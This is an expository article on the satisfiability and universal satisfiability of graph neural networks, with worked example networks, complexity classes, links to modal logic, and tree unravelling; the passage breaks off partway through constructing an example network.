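# Satisfiability and universal satisfiability of graph neural networks

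## How does a graph neural network say yes or no about a node?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a collection of nodes joined by edges. It computes a list of numbers for every node, in several rounds, from the node's own numbers and from sums over other nodes. Chemists apply GNNs to molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and others apply them to social networks and knowledge graphs. Grohe, in *Logic and the Power of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, adds the calculation of power flow in electrical grids. Some tasks require a quantity, such as the melting temperature of a molecule or the price of a piece of furniture (Schwarzentruber, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*). Others require a yes or a no, such as whether a website should recommend a certain person. A GNN that outputs yes or no for each node works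 as a test on nodes, and satisfiability and universal satisfiability are two questions about what such a test can ever accept.

### Graphs, colours and input numbers

Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, give definitions for directed graphs. A graph has a finite, non-empty set V of nodes and a set E of edges, which are ordered pairs of nodes. An edge (v, u), drawn v→u, makes u an out-neighbour of v and v an in-neighbour of u. A node may have an edge to itself. An undirected graph is a directed graph in which u→v is an edge whenever v→u is, so each node's out-neighbours are the same as its in-neighbours.

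Each graph also has a fixed number n of colours. A colour is a set of nodes, so a node may have one colour, several or none. Colours represent yes-or-no facts about the nodes, for instance that a power plant is a wind farm or that it serves more than a thousand users.

Each node starts with n numbers, one for each colour. The i-th number is 1 if the node has colour i and 0 otherwise. If the colours are red and blue, a node that is only red starts with (1, 0), a node with both colours starts with (1, 1), and a node with neither starts with (0, 0). The calculation doesn't use names or serial numbers for nodes, so if two graphs differ only in how their nodes are labelled or drawn, corresponding nodes get the same answer.

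### What one layer computes

The network consists of L layers. Write x₀(v) for the input numbers of node v and x_ℓ(v) for its numbers after layer ℓ. The layer computes

$$x_\ell(v) = f_\ell\Big(C_\ell\, x_{\ell-1}(v) + A^{\mathrm{out}}_\ell \sum_{u:\, v\to u} x_{\ell-1}(u) + A^{\mathrm{in}}_\ell \sum_{u:\, u\to v} x_{\ell-1}(u) + R_\ell \sum_{u\in V} x_{\ell-1}(u) + b_\ell\Big)$$

Five parts stand inside the large brackets:

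1. the node's own previous numbers, multiplied by a matrix C of weights;
2. the sum of the previous numbers of all its out-neighbours, multiplied by a matrix A^out;
3. the corresponding sum over its in-neighbours, multiplied by A^in;
4. the sum over all nodes of the graph, multiplied by R, which goes by the name of global readout;
5. a constant list b, the bias.

The layer then applies the activation function f to each entry of the total separately. If a matrix contains only zeros, its term adds nothing to the total. The length of the list may change from layer to layer, so a network can start with one number per node, have twenty in the middle and finish with one.

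Training fixes the matrices and biases. The network then applies the same weights at every node of every graph, so it can run on a graph with three nodes or three million. Benedikt and colleagues require all weights to be rational numbers, so that one can write the whole network down exactly and give it to an algorithm as input. Grohe lists the mean and the maximum as alternatives to the sum. If all of a node's neighbours are red, a network that takes sums can distinguish one neighbour from five, but a network that takes means cannot.

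The two most important activation functions in what follows are ReLU and truncated ReLU. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with 0 and leaves other values unchanged, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Truncated ReLU (TrReLU) also replaces values above 1 with 1, so TrReLU(x) = max(0, min(x, 1)). Both turn −3 into 0 and leave 0.4 unchanged, but ReLU leaves 5 unchanged while TrReLU turns it into 1.

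Truncation happens after the summing, so a layer with truncated ReLU can still compare large counts. For example, TrReLU(number of red out-neighbours − number of blue out-neighbours) is 1 exactly when the red ones outnumber the blue ones. The layer's outputs all lie between 0 and 1, so it cannot pass the count itself to the next layer as one number, whereas a ReLU layer can pass on a count of any size.

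### The final yes or no

After the last layer, each node has a list of numbers. The network accepts the node if the first number is at least 1/2 and rejects it otherwise. For example, a network with one layer, truncated ReLU, and a weight of 1/6 on the number of red out-neighbours rejects a node with two red out-neighbours, which gets 2/6, and accepts a node with three, which gets 3/6.

The value 1/2 is a convention, and Benedikt and colleagues note that other thresholds leave their results unchanged. In Schwarzentruber's version, the network instead accepts a node when a weighted sum of the final numbers is at least 0. In either version, the answer is about a node in a particular graph, and it may change if the same red node appears in another graph with different neighbours.

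### A worked example: the network N1

Let N1 be a network for graphs whose only colour is red. It should accept a node exactly when the node is not red and has at least one red out-neighbour. Two layers with truncated ReLU are enough.

Each node v has one input number, r = red(v), which is 1 if the node is red and 0 otherwise. Layer 1 keeps r and computes s = TrReLU(number of red out-neighbours), which is 1 if the node has at least one red out-neighbour and 0 otherwise. In the formula, the matrix C has the entries 1 and 0, the matrix A^out has the entries 0 and 1, and everything else is zero. Layer 2 uses only the node's own numbers and outputs TrReLU(s − r).

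Now run N1 on the graph a→b→c in which only c is red.

| Node | r | Red out-neighbours | s | s − r | Output | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | no |

The outputs for a, b and c are 0, 1 and 0, so N1 accepts only b. It rejects a because a's only out-neighbour, b, is not red. N1 sums over neighbours only once, so it doesn't matter for a that b points to a red node. If both arrows are reversed, giving c→b→a, N1 accepts no node, because b is still c's only neighbour but no longer points to it.

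With these weights, N1 needs the truncation in layer 1 to reject every red node. Suppose that ReLU replaces truncated ReLU in both layers while the weights stay the same, and consider a red node with three red out-neighbours. Layer 1 gives s = 3, layer 2 gives ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, and the network wrongly accepts the node. In the original N1, s is at most 1, so layer 2 always gives 0 for a red node after subtracting r = 1. The ReLU version can be repaired by storing one more number per node, because TrReLU(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for every x. Layer 1 computes ReLU(k) and ReLU(k − 1), where k is the number of red out-neighbours, and layer 2 takes the difference before subtracting r. The same construction works for any network with truncated ReLU, so some network with ReLU can perform the same test.

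The weights of N1 come from a general recipe. Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, let each number in a node's list stand for one condition, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and build complicated conditions out of simple ones. If p and q are such numbers, then

- "not p" is TrReLU(1 − p);
- "p and q" is TrReLU(p + q − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1;
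- "at least N neighbours satisfy p" is TrReLU(m − N + 1), where m is the sum of p over the neighbours.

For N1 the conditions are "not red", which gives 1 − r, and "at least one red out-neighbour", which gives s. Joining them with the rule for "and" yields TrReLU(s + (1 − r) − 1) = TrReLU(s − r). Since the rules can be nested, a network with more layers can test, for example, whether a node has at least three neighbours that have no blue neighbour. Barceló and colleagues worked with undirected graphs, but the same construction works for out-neighbours without change.

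### How far a network can reach

N1 never sums over in-neighbours and has no global readout. Benedikt and colleagues sort networks by these two properties. A network is local if it sums only over a node's neighbours, which means every readout matrix R is zero. It is outgoing-only if it never sums over in-neighbours, which means every matrix A^in is zero. The two restrictions are independent, so there are four families.

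| Family | Sum over out-neighbours | Sum over in-neighbours | Sum over all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, outgoing-only | yes | no | no |
| Local, both directions | yes | yes | no |
| Global, outgoing-only | yes | no | yes |
| Global, both directions | yes | yes | yes |

A "yes" in the table means that the network may use the sum, so each local network also belongs to the corresponding global family, with a readout weight of zero. N1 belongs to all four families. On undirected graphs, in and out are the same, so only the distinction between local and global remains.

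Global readout gives every node the same extra term. This term can help tell nodes apart because the nodes differ in their other numbers, so adding it can lift some of them over the threshold while leaving others below. For example, a global network can express the rule "the node is red, and there is a blue node somewhere in the graph". Layer 1 keeps r and computes t = TrReLU(number of blue nodes in the graph), and layer 2 outputs TrReLU(r + t − 1). The network accepts exactly the red nodes if the graph contains a blue node, and accepts no nodes otherwise.

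Barceló and colleagues showed that no local network can compute this rule, whatever its weights. Each layer of a local network carries information across one edge, so with L layers a node's final numbers depend only on what lies within L steps of it. In a row of L + 2 red nodes, the last node is L + 1 steps from the first. If the last node is recoloured blue, the correct answer for the first node changes from no to yes, but its final numbers stay the same, so the network must be wrong on one of the two graphs.

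### Accuracy and verification

Barceló and colleagues also trained networks on this rule. Local networks with seven layers correctly labelled 96.5% of the nodes on random graphs of the same size as those in training, 95.8% on larger random graphs, and about 89% on graphs in the shape of a line. Roughly a fifth of the nodes were true cases, so labelling every node "no" would score about 80%. A global network with a single layer labelled every node correctly. The argument above shows that the local network could not have learned the rule, though the 96.5% figure alone might suggest that it more or less had.

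Measuring a network's accuracy means running it on a finite collection of graphs and counting the right answers. To verify the network, one has to prove, for fixed weights, that a statement holds for every possible input, including graphs larger than any in the test set. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer et al., 2025) compares this to proving ordinary computer programs correct. One of its examples is checking whether every power plant that a network classifies as essential has at least three substations.

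### What it takes for an algorithm to answer

There are infinitely many graphs, so it is not obvious that a computer can settle such a statement. A yes-or-no problem is *decidable* if a single algorithm stops with the correct answer on every input. Sälzer and Lange (2022) use "formally verifiable" to mean the same thing in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*.

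The difficult part is guaranteeing that the procedure always stops. To find out whether a network accepts at least one node in some graph, a computer could run the network on every graph with one node, then every graph with two nodes, and so on. There are only finitely many graphs for a given number of nodes and colours, so this search eventually reaches every graph, and it stops if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, it runs forever, and someone waiting for it can't tell whether it will stop later. A decision procedure therefore needs a further argument, such as a bound on the size of the graphs that have to be tried.

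Computer scientists measure the computing resources needed to solve a decidable problem against the size of its input. Here the input is the network, so its size is the number of symbols needed to write down the layers and weights. The algorithm has to look for a graph, which may be far larger than the network. "Polynomial" below means bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube, and "exponential" means bounded by 2 raised to such a polynomial.

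- A problem is in NP if every yes has a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.
- A problem is in EXP if an algorithm can solve it in exponential time.
- A problem is in NEXP if every yes has a certificate of at most exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time.

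A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is *complete* for it. A PSPACE-complete problem is thus among the most difficult in PSPACE, and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in PSPACE.

Each class on the list contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that NP and NEXP differ, but for most neighbouring pairs, including NP and PSPACE, nobody has shown that the larger class contains more problems. Hardness also concerns the worst case, so a problem can be NP-complete even if software solves many of the instances that come up in practice. Satisfiability is easy to settle for a network as small as N1, because the three-node graph above shows that it accepts some node.

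## What do the two questions ask, and where does the extra quantifier come from?

The graph a→b→c proves that N1 accepts some node. It doesn't settle whether N1 could accept all the nodes of some graph at once. Benedikt and colleagues have a name for each property:

- A network N is *satisfiable* if there are a graph G and a node v of G such that N accepts v in G.
- A network N is *universally satisfiable* if there is a graph G such that N accepts every node v of G.

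In symbols, with V(G) for the set of nodes of G, the definitions differ in one place:

$$\text{satisfiable:}\qquad \exists G\;\; \exists v\in V(G)\;\; N \text{ accepts } v \text{ in } G$$

$$\text{universally satisfiable:}\qquad \exists G\;\; \forall v\in V(G)\;\; N \text{ accepts } v \text{ in } G$$

The *existence question* is whether a given network is satisfiable, and the *universal question* is whether it is universally satisfiable. A *witness* is a graph that makes the answer yes. For the existence question, the witness also has a marked node, which the network accepts.

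"Universally" refers to all the nodes of a single graph, so a universally satisfiable network may reject nodes in every other graph. For example, let N2 be the single-layer network that outputs TrReLU(number of red out-neighbours), so that it accepts exactly the nodes with at least one red out-neighbour. A graph consisting of one red node with an edge to itself is a witness for the universal question, because the node is its own red out-neighbour. If we remove the edge, N2 rejects the node, but N2 is still universally satisfiable.

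Every universally satisfiable network is also satisfiable, because the witness graph has at least one node by definition, and any of its nodes can serve as the marked node. If the definition allowed an empty graph, every network would be trivially universally satisfiable, because that graph has no node to reject.

The converse fails, and N1 is a counterexample. If N1 accepted every node of some graph, then each node v would have an edge to a red node u. N1 would have to accept u as well, but it accepts only nodes that are not red. So no such graph exists, although N1 is satisfiable.

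Graphs are also finite by definition, which matters for the universal question. *Completing the Picture* (Bednarczyk, Kieroński and Witkowski, 2018) gives an example from logic that carries over to networks. The corresponding network accepts a node if it has a red in-neighbour, an in-neighbour that is not red, and at most one out-neighbour. If all m nodes of a graph passed this test, the graph would have at least 2m edges, counting those that arrive at each node, but at most m, counting those that leave, which is impossible for finite m. The network is therefore not universally satisfiable. It would be if infinite graphs were allowed, because every node passes in an infinite binary tree whose edges point towards the root and whose nodes each have one red and one non-red child. For the existence question, three nodes suffice, a red one and a non-red one that both point to a third. Allowing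 infinite graphs could never change the answer to the existence question for a local network, as long as each node has finitely many neighbours, because with L layers only the finitely many nodes within L steps of the marked node matter.

### Four patterns

Each of the two quantifiers can be "there is" or "for all", which gives four properties.

| Pattern | Property of the network | Example that lacks the property in the next row |
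|---|---|---|
| ∃G ∃v | It accepts some node of some graph (satisfiable). | N1 |
| ∃G ∀v | It accepts all nodes of some graph (universally satisfiable). | N2 |
| ∀G ∃v | It accepts some node of every graph. | N1 with yes and no exchanged |
| ∀G ∀v | It accepts all nodes of every graph. | (last row) |

Each property implies the ones above it. The only surprising step is from the third row to the second. If a network accepts some node of every graph, then it accepts the only node of a one-node graph, and so it accepts every node of that graph.

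The examples show that none of these implications can be reversed. N2 rejects the node of a single-node graph without edges, so it lacks the third property. The network in the third row accepts a node if it is red or has no red out-neighbour. It accepts at least one node in every graph, because it accepts any red node and accepts every node if none are red. But it rejects b in a→b→c, where c is red and b is not. A network that always outputs 1 has all four properties.

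### The complement network

An algorithm for the existence question and one for the universal question are enough to settle all four properties if any network N can be converted into a *complement*, a network that accepts exactly the nodes that N rejects.

An extra layer that applies the earlier rule for "not" turns the output y into TrReLU(1 − y). This negates the network unless y is exactly 1/2, the threshold. It works for N1, whose outputs are always 0 or 1. On a→b→c they are 0, 1 and 0, and the extra layer turns them into 1, 0 and 1. But if y is 1/2, then 1 − y is also 1/2, so both networks accept the node. The earlier network with a weight of 1/6 on the number of red out-neighbours outputs 1/2 at every node with three red out-neighbours, so the rule fails there.

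The complement has to accept when y < 1/2, and acceptance is a condition of the form "at least 1/2". What helps is that outputs can't lie arbitrarily close to 1/2 without reaching it. Benedikt and colleagues proved that a network with truncated ReLU and rational weights has only finitely many possible outputs over all graphs, and that these lie on a grid of fractions. The argument goes layer by layer:

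1. The input numbers are 0 and 1, which are whole numbers.
2. Let q₁ be a common denominator of all weights and biases in layer 1. Sums of whole numbers multiplied by these weights are multiples of 1/q₁, however many neighbours a node has. Truncation leaves such a number alone or replaces it with 0 or 1, which are multiples of 1/q₁ too.
3. If the numbers after one layer are multiples of 1/p and the next layer's weights have the common denominator q, then the numbers after that layer are multiples of 1/(pq).

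So there is a whole number p, computable from the weights alone, such that every final output is k/p for some whole number k between 0 and p. Now add the layer

$$z = \mathrm{TrReLU}(p - 2p\,y).$$

For y = k/p, the number in brackets is the integer p − 2k. If N accepts the node, then 2k ≥ p, the integer is at most 0, and z = 0. If N rejects it, then 2k < p, the integer is at least 1, and z = 1. In the example with weight 1/6, p is 6. A node with three red out-neighbours gives 6 − 6 = 0, so the complement rejects it. A node with two gives 6 − 4 = 2, which TrReLU cuts to 1, so the complement accepts it.

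The number p can be very large, but its number of digits is polynomial in the size of the network, so the complement can be written down in polynomial time. The new layer uses only the node's own number, so the complement of a local network is local, and the complement of an outgoing-only network is outgoing-only. With ReLU instead of truncated ReLU, there are infinitely many possible outputs, but they are still multiples of 1/p, so the same layer with ReLU also produces the complement.

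Rational weights are essential here. Benedikt and colleagues give the example of a one-layer network with one colour that weights out-neighbours by √2 and in-neighbours by −1. Its outputs are TrReLU(√2·s − t) for whole numbers s and t. These take infinitely many values between 0 and 1, including values arbitrarily close to 1/2 from below, so no p exists.

With complements available, the two remaining patterns reduce to the two questions. Write N′ for the complement of N.

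- "N accepts some node of every graph" is false exactly when there is a graph in which N rejects every node, which means that N′ accepts every node of it. So the statement holds exactly when N′ is *not universally satisfiable*.
- "N accepts all nodes of every graph" is false exactly when N rejects some node of some graph, which means that N′ accepts it. So the statement holds exactly when N′ is *not satisfiable*.

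Safety requirements usually have the form ∀G ∀v. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) gives the example that a network should never accept a red node with more than three blue neighbours. To test this for a network N, we build a second network that accepts exactly the red nodes that have at least four blue neighbours and are accepted by N. The requirement holds exactly when the second network is not satisfiable. If it is satisfiable, the witness is a graph in which N violates the requirement.

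### Counting alternations

Logicians measure the complexity of a statement with quantifiers by counting its blocks of neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind. The existence question, ∃G ∃v, has one block, because its two quantifiers can be merged into "there is a pair consisting of a graph and a node". The universal question, ∃G ∀v, has two blocks, because the graph has to be fixed first and has to work for all of its nodes. The switch from one block to the next is called a *quantifier alternation*, so the existence question has none and the universal question has one. Exchanging yes and no answers turns every "there is" into "for all" and vice versa, which preserves the number of alternations, so ∀G ∀v has none and ∀G ∃v has one.

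The kind of quantifiers matters, however many networks are involved. Two networks N and M are *equivalent* if they accept the same nodes in every graph. Benedikt and colleagues point out that equivalence, like satisfiability, requires no quantifier alternation. It has the form ∀G ∀v, followed by "N accepts v exactly when M does".

Testing equivalence amounts to testing satisfiability. We can run N and M side by side in one larger network and use the layer TrReLU(2p·y − p + 1) to round their outputs to b and c, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The larger network then outputs TrReLU(b − c) + TrReLU(c − b), which is 1 where N and M disagree and 0 where they agree. So N and M are equivalent exactly when the larger network is unsatisfiable. Conversely, N is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to a network that rejects everything. Benedikt and colleagues don't list separate results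 for equivalence because their satisfiability results apply to it in both directions.

### What the alternation does not cost

In much of computer science, an extra alternation between "there is" and "for all" makes a problem look harder. For example, an electronic circuit can be replaced by a smaller one if there is a smaller circuit such that, for all inputs, the outputs agree. With 100 input wires there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so checking even one proposed circuit by trying every input is infeasible.

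The "for all" in the universal question is much easier to handle, because it ranges over the nodes of a graph that is already fixed. Running the network layer by layer produces the final numbers of all nodes anyway, so checking them all adds hardly any work. The universal question requires comparing every node's final number with 1/2, whereas the existence question requires this only for the marked node. For a graph with a thousand nodes, that means a thousand comparisons instead of one.

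The blind search through all finite graphs therefore confirms every yes for both the universal question and the existence question, but confirming a no is difficult. For the properties ∀G ∃v and ∀G ∀v, the search instead confirms every no by finding a counterexample, and confirming a yes is the hard part.

The two questions also have the same complexity upper bounds when the size of the graph is limited in advance. Suppose the input consists of a network and a number m, and the task is to find a witness with at most m nodes. If m is given in unary, as a row of m strokes, the input has length at least m, and both problems are in NP. The certificate is the graph itself, with m² bits for the edges and nm bits for the n colours. Checking it means running the network once, on numbers with polynomially many digits. If m is written in decimal, a 30-digit m can require a graph that no computer could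 store. The certificate may then be exponentially longer than the input, so the same argument places both problems only in NEXP.

For global networks the alternation disappears altogether, because the network itself can perform the loop. Start from a network N and add the complement layer, so that z(u) is 1 if N rejects u and 0 if N accepts it. Then add a layer that computes

$$\mathrm{TrReLU}\Big(1 - \sum_{u\in V} z(u)\Big)$$

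at every node. The sum is the number of rejected nodes, so the result is 1 everywhere if N accepts the whole graph and 0 everywhere otherwise. The new network is satisfiable exactly when N is universally satisfiable. There is a similar construction in the opposite direction. Round the outputs of N to 0 or 1, and let every node output TrReLU(number of accepted nodes). This network accepts all nodes of a graph as soon as N accepts one of them, so it is universally satisfiable exactly when N is satisfiable. Each question thus translates into the other at the price of two layers, and an algorithm for one would give an algorithm for the other.

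A local network cannot count the rejected nodes of the whole graph, so the translation would turn it into a global network, which belongs to a more difficult family. The two questions can therefore differ in difficulty for local networks.

### The same two questions in modal logic

Logicians studied this difference long before there were graph neural networks. Modal logic is a language for describing the nodes of directed graphs. Modal logicians call these nodes worlds. Formulas are built from colours with "not", "and" and the operator ◇, where ◇ψ holds at a node if at least one of its out-neighbours satisfies ψ. N1 tests whether a node satisfies ¬red ∧ ◇red, "not red, and some out-neighbour is red". The basic system, K, places no restriction on the edges.

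The construction from Barceló and colleagues turns any such formula into a local, outgoing-only network with truncated ReLU that accepts exactly the nodes where the formula holds. The existence question for this network is satisfiability of the formula, also called *local* satisfiability. The universal question is *global* satisfiability, where the formula must hold at every world of some model.

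Spaan (1993), in *Complexity of Modal Logics*, gives an algorithm for each. The one for local satisfiability is a variant of a procedure by Richard Ladner. To find out whether a formula φ can hold at some node, it proceeds as follows:

1. Guess which parts of φ hold at the node, and check that the guess is consistent and includes φ.
2. For each part ◇ψ in the guess, there must be an out-neighbour that satisfies ψ, along with everything that the guess requires of all out-neighbours. Test whether such a neighbour is possible by the same method.
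3. When the test of one neighbour is finished, erase it and reuse the memory for the next.

Each step to a neighbour removes one layer of ◇, so the procedure never goes deeper than the nesting of ◇ in φ. It stores only one path of nodes at a time, which takes memory proportional to the square of the length of φ. For ¬red ∧ ◇red, it guesses a non-red node, determines that this node needs a red out-neighbour, checks that a red node with no further requirements is possible, and returns yes. Local satisfiability for K is PSPACE-complete.

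For global satisfiability, this method fails at step 2 because an out-neighbour must satisfy φ as well as ψ, its own out-neighbours must satisfy φ again, and so on without end. Spaan instead starts with a list of every consistent set of parts of φ that contains φ itself. Each set is a candidate for what might hold at a node. The procedure deletes each set that contains some ◇ψ for which no set on the list could serve as the out-neighbour. A deletion may leave other sets without a suitable neighbour, so the procedure repeats this step until nothing changes. The list is at most exponentially long and each round shortens it, so the procedure runs in exponential time.

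Any sets that survive form a witness, with the sets as nodes and all permitted edges between them. This witness is finite but may be exponentially large. For ¬red ∧ ◇red, every candidate set contains "not red" and requires a red out-neighbour. No candidate contains "red", so the first round deletes them all, and the answer is no.

Spaan also considers K with an added operator for "at every node", and satisfiability for this extended language is EXP-complete. In the hard instances, one formula has to hold at some node and another at every node. Marx, in *Complexity of Modal Logic*, treats this combination as the general problem, with both questions as special cases. Dropping the condition on every node gives the existence question, and dropping the condition on some node gives the universal question.

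One might suspect that the mixture is harder than its second ingredient, but a small construction rules this out. Suppose that φ₁ should hold somewhere and φ₂ everywhere. Add an auxiliary node of a new colour, the hub, and a second new colour for a starting node. Then require that

- every ordinary node satisfies φ₂ and has an edge to a hub;
- every hub has an edge to a starting node;
- every starting node is an ordinary node that satisfies φ₁.

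Inside φ₁ and φ₂, ◇ refers only to ordinary out-neighbours, so that the hubs don't interfere. Together, these requirements form a single condition on all nodes. Every node can reach a starting node in at most two steps, so φ₁ must hold somewhere. Global satisfiability for K is therefore EXP-complete by itself. For a richer modal language that can count both out-neighbours and in-neighbours, Bednarczyk and colleagues likewise report that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete "in a world" and EXP-complete "in all worlds".

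An EXP-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers believe the same of PSPACE-complete problems, but no one has proved it. The two results therefore differ in what they establish, even though PSPACE and EXP may turn out to be the same class.

The alternation does not always raise the complexity in modal logic either. If we allow only graphs in which every node has an edge to every node, including itself, then "φ holds at all out-neighbours" means "φ holds everywhere", so the ordinary language can express the universal question. Spaan shows that a satisfiable formula with k modal operators can be satisfied in such a graph with at most k + 1 nodes, which puts both questions in NP.

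The other extreme is a class of graphs for which the existence question is decidable and the universal question isn't. Every node in these graphs has at most two out-neighbours and can reach at most three nodes in exactly two steps. A formula with nesting depth k concerns only the nodes within k steps, and there are fewer than 2^(k+1) of them, so trying all graphs up to that size settles the existence question. For the universal question, a formula can require every node to have one out-neighbour called "right" and another called "up". The four two-step paths (right-right, right-up, up-right and up-up) lead to at most three nodes, so two of them must end at the same node. Spaan uses colours as a counter to ensure that these can only be right-up and up-right.

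Every node then sits at the corner of a square, and the squares join up into a grid. On this grid, a formula can describe the problem of covering an infinite quarter of the plane with coloured tiles whose edges match. No algorithm solves this problem for all sets of tiles. If the condition holds at only one node, it produces at most a few squares near that node.

The same researcher returned to the subject under a different surname in Hemaspaandra (1996). *The Price of Universality* proves that for modal logics with several independent kinds of edges, adding "at every node" makes satisfiability EXP-hard except in special cases, which the paper lists in full.

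The undecidable example depends on restricting the class of graphs and allowing infinite ones, so it doesn't transfer to networks that run on all finite graphs. The lower bound for K does transfer, because formulas can be turned into networks in polynomial time, as Benedikt and colleagues note, and any globally satisfiable K formula holds at every node of some finite graph. The universal question is therefore EXP-hard even for local, outgoing-only networks with truncated ReLU, for which the existence question is PSPACE-complete.

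Part of the reason is that if a local network has a witness for the existence question, it has one that is a tree, while for the universal question a tree often isn't enough. The other part is that the universal question needs a sentence that begins with "for every node", whereas a formula about a single node is enough for the existence question. Benedikt and colleagues express the universal question in a larger logic called GP². Lu and Tan (2022) proved in *On Two-Variable Guarded Fragment Logic with Expressive Local Presburger Constraints* that the satisfiability problem for GP² is EXP-complete.

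## Why is one accepted node easier to arrange than a whole graph of accepted nodes?

To make a local network with L layers accept one node, we only have to arrange the graph within L steps of that node, because each layer carries information across one edge. A step may follow an edge in either direction, since a local network may sum over in-neighbours as well as out-neighbours. Deleting every node further away doesn't change the accepted node's final numbers, so the remaining graph is enough to show that the network can accept a node.

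Benedikt and colleagues also turn this piece into a tree. No edges connect the subtrees below different children, so an algorithm can plan each subtree separately. If the network has to accept every node, neither the cutting nor the conversion to a tree is guaranteed to work.

### Turning a graph into a tree

The *unravelling* of a graph at a node v is a tree whose nodes are walks. A walk starts at v and moves along edges, forwards or backwards, and it may visit the same node several times. The construction has four rules:

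- The tree contains one node for each walk of at most L steps, except for walks that cross an edge and then immediately cross the same edge back.
- The root is the walk with no steps, and the children of a walk are the walks that extend it by one step.
- Each tree node has the colours of the graph node where its walk ends.
- A tree edge points away from the root if the last step went forwards, and towards the root if it went backwards.

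Suppose a graph has three red nodes, a, b and c, where a and b point to each other and c points to b. Its unravelling at a, for L = 2, has seven nodes.

| Walk from a | Ends at | Edge in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | (root) |
| a→b | b | from the root to this node |
| a←b | b | from this node to the root |
| a→b→a | a | from a→b to this node |
| a→b←c | c | from this node to a→b |
| a←b←a | a | from this node to a←b |
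| a←b←c | c | from this node to a←b |

The tree omits the walks a→b←a and a←b→a because they step straight back. The tree node a→b is a copy of b, which has two in-neighbours in the graph, a and c. The copy also has two in-neighbours, its parent (a copy of a) and its child a→b←c. Including a→b←a would add a second copy of a and give the node three in-neighbours. A network that accepts exactly the nodes that have an out-neighbour with at least three red in-neighbours would then accept the root, although it rejects a in the graph.

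The walk a→b→a also returns to a, but it belongs in the tree because its second step follows a different edge, b→a. Without this walk, the copy of b would have no out-neighbour. Outgoing-only networks don't need this distinction, because forward walks are enough for them and never cross an edge backwards.

### Why the root keeps its numbers

Benedikt and colleagues prove that every local network with L layers computes the same numbers at the tree's root as at the original node. They prove the stronger claim that after ℓ layers, every tree node at depth L − ℓ or less has the same numbers as the graph node where its walk ends.

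1. Before the first layer, this holds for the whole tree, because the colours are the same.
2. Suppose it holds after ℓ − 1 layers, and take a tree node at depth L − ℓ or less. Its parent and children are at depth L − ℓ + 1 or less, so their numbers are still right. They match the neighbours of the graph node one for one, in both directions, so the sums agree and layer ℓ computes the same numbers.
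3. After all L layers, the statement covers depth 0, which is the root.

The part of the tree with guaranteed numbers shrinks by one level per layer. For example, let N3 be the network that accepts a node if some out-neighbour has at least two red in-neighbours. Layer 1 computes s = TrReLU(number of red in-neighbours − 1), and layer 2 computes TrReLU(sum of s over the out-neighbours). In the three-node graph, only b has s = 1, so N3 accepts a and c, which point to b, and rejects b. In the tree, the root points to the node a→b, which also has s = 1, so N3 accepts the root. But it rejects the leaf a→b→a, which is also a copy of a, because this leaf has no out-neighbours.

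The rejected leaf does not matter for the existence question, where only the root has to be accepted. So a satisfiable local network always accepts the root of some tree of depth at most L. Similarly, Schwarzentruber proves that a satisfiable modal logic formula holds at the root of some tree no deeper than the nesting of ◇ in the formula.

Unravelling also turns an infinite witness into a finite tree if each node has finitely many neighbours. The decision procedure for the existence question must separately determine how wide the tree has to be.

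### The edge of the tree

For the universal question, the network has to accept the leaves too. Unravelling a universal witness to a greater depth D still guarantees the right final numbers only for nodes down to depth D − L, not for those in the last L levels. Those levels can contain most of the tree. If every node above the last level has two children, the last level alone contains more than half of all nodes.

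A network that accepts exactly the red nodes accepts every node of an all-red tree, including the leaves. But the network N2 accepts a node only if it has at least one red out-neighbour, so it rejects every leaf. An edge to a red node is enough to make N2 accept one node, but if N2 accepts all nodes of a finite graph, the graph must contain a cycle. Every node of such a graph has a red out-neighbour, so a walk can start at any node and keep moving to red out-neighbours. After as many steps as the graph has nodes, the walk has visited some node twice, and the part between the two visits is a cycle. The smallest universal witness for N2 is a single red node with an edge to itself.

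With N2, we can close up a graph by sending an edge from the last node back to an earlier one. The earlier node gains an in-neighbour, but N2 never sums over in-neighbours, so its output stays the same. A version of this repair works for every local, outgoing-only network with truncated ReLU. Suppose that such a network accepts every node of an infinite graph in which each node has finitely many out-neighbours. We can build a finite graph that it accepts everywhere:

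1. For each node, write down its numbers before the first layer and after every layer. Benedikt and colleagues call this list the node's *history*. Since the possible numbers lie on a finite grid, only finitely many histories occur.
2. For each history that occurs, choose one node that has it. Let k be the largest number of out-neighbours of any chosen node, or 1 if none of them has any.
3. The new graph contains k copies of each chosen node, with the same colours. If a chosen node had three out-neighbours with a certain history, each of its copies gets edges to three copies of the node chosen for that history.
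4. Layer by layer, each copy gets the same numbers as the node it was copied from, because its own previous numbers and the sum over its out-neighbours are the same. So the network accepts every copy.

For this family, allowing infinite graphs with finitely many out-neighbours per node would not change the answer to the universal question. In step 3, however, some copies may receive far more incoming edges than the original node had, so a network that sums over in-neighbours could compute different values for the copies than for the original.

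### A test that only infinite graphs pass everywhere

Let N4 be a network that accepts a node if it has at least two out-neighbours and at most one in-neighbour. This is the earlier example of a binary tree with its edges turned round and its colours removed. Three layers with truncated ReLU are enough:

1. Layer 1 ignores its input and gives every node the number 1, using a bias of 1. Summing this number over neighbours then counts them. Write d_out and d_in for the two counts.
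2. Layer 2 computes p = TrReLU(d_out − 1) and q = TrReLU(2 − d_in). The number p is 0 for zero or one out-neighbours and 1 for two or more, while q is 1 for zero or one in-neighbours and 0 for two or more.
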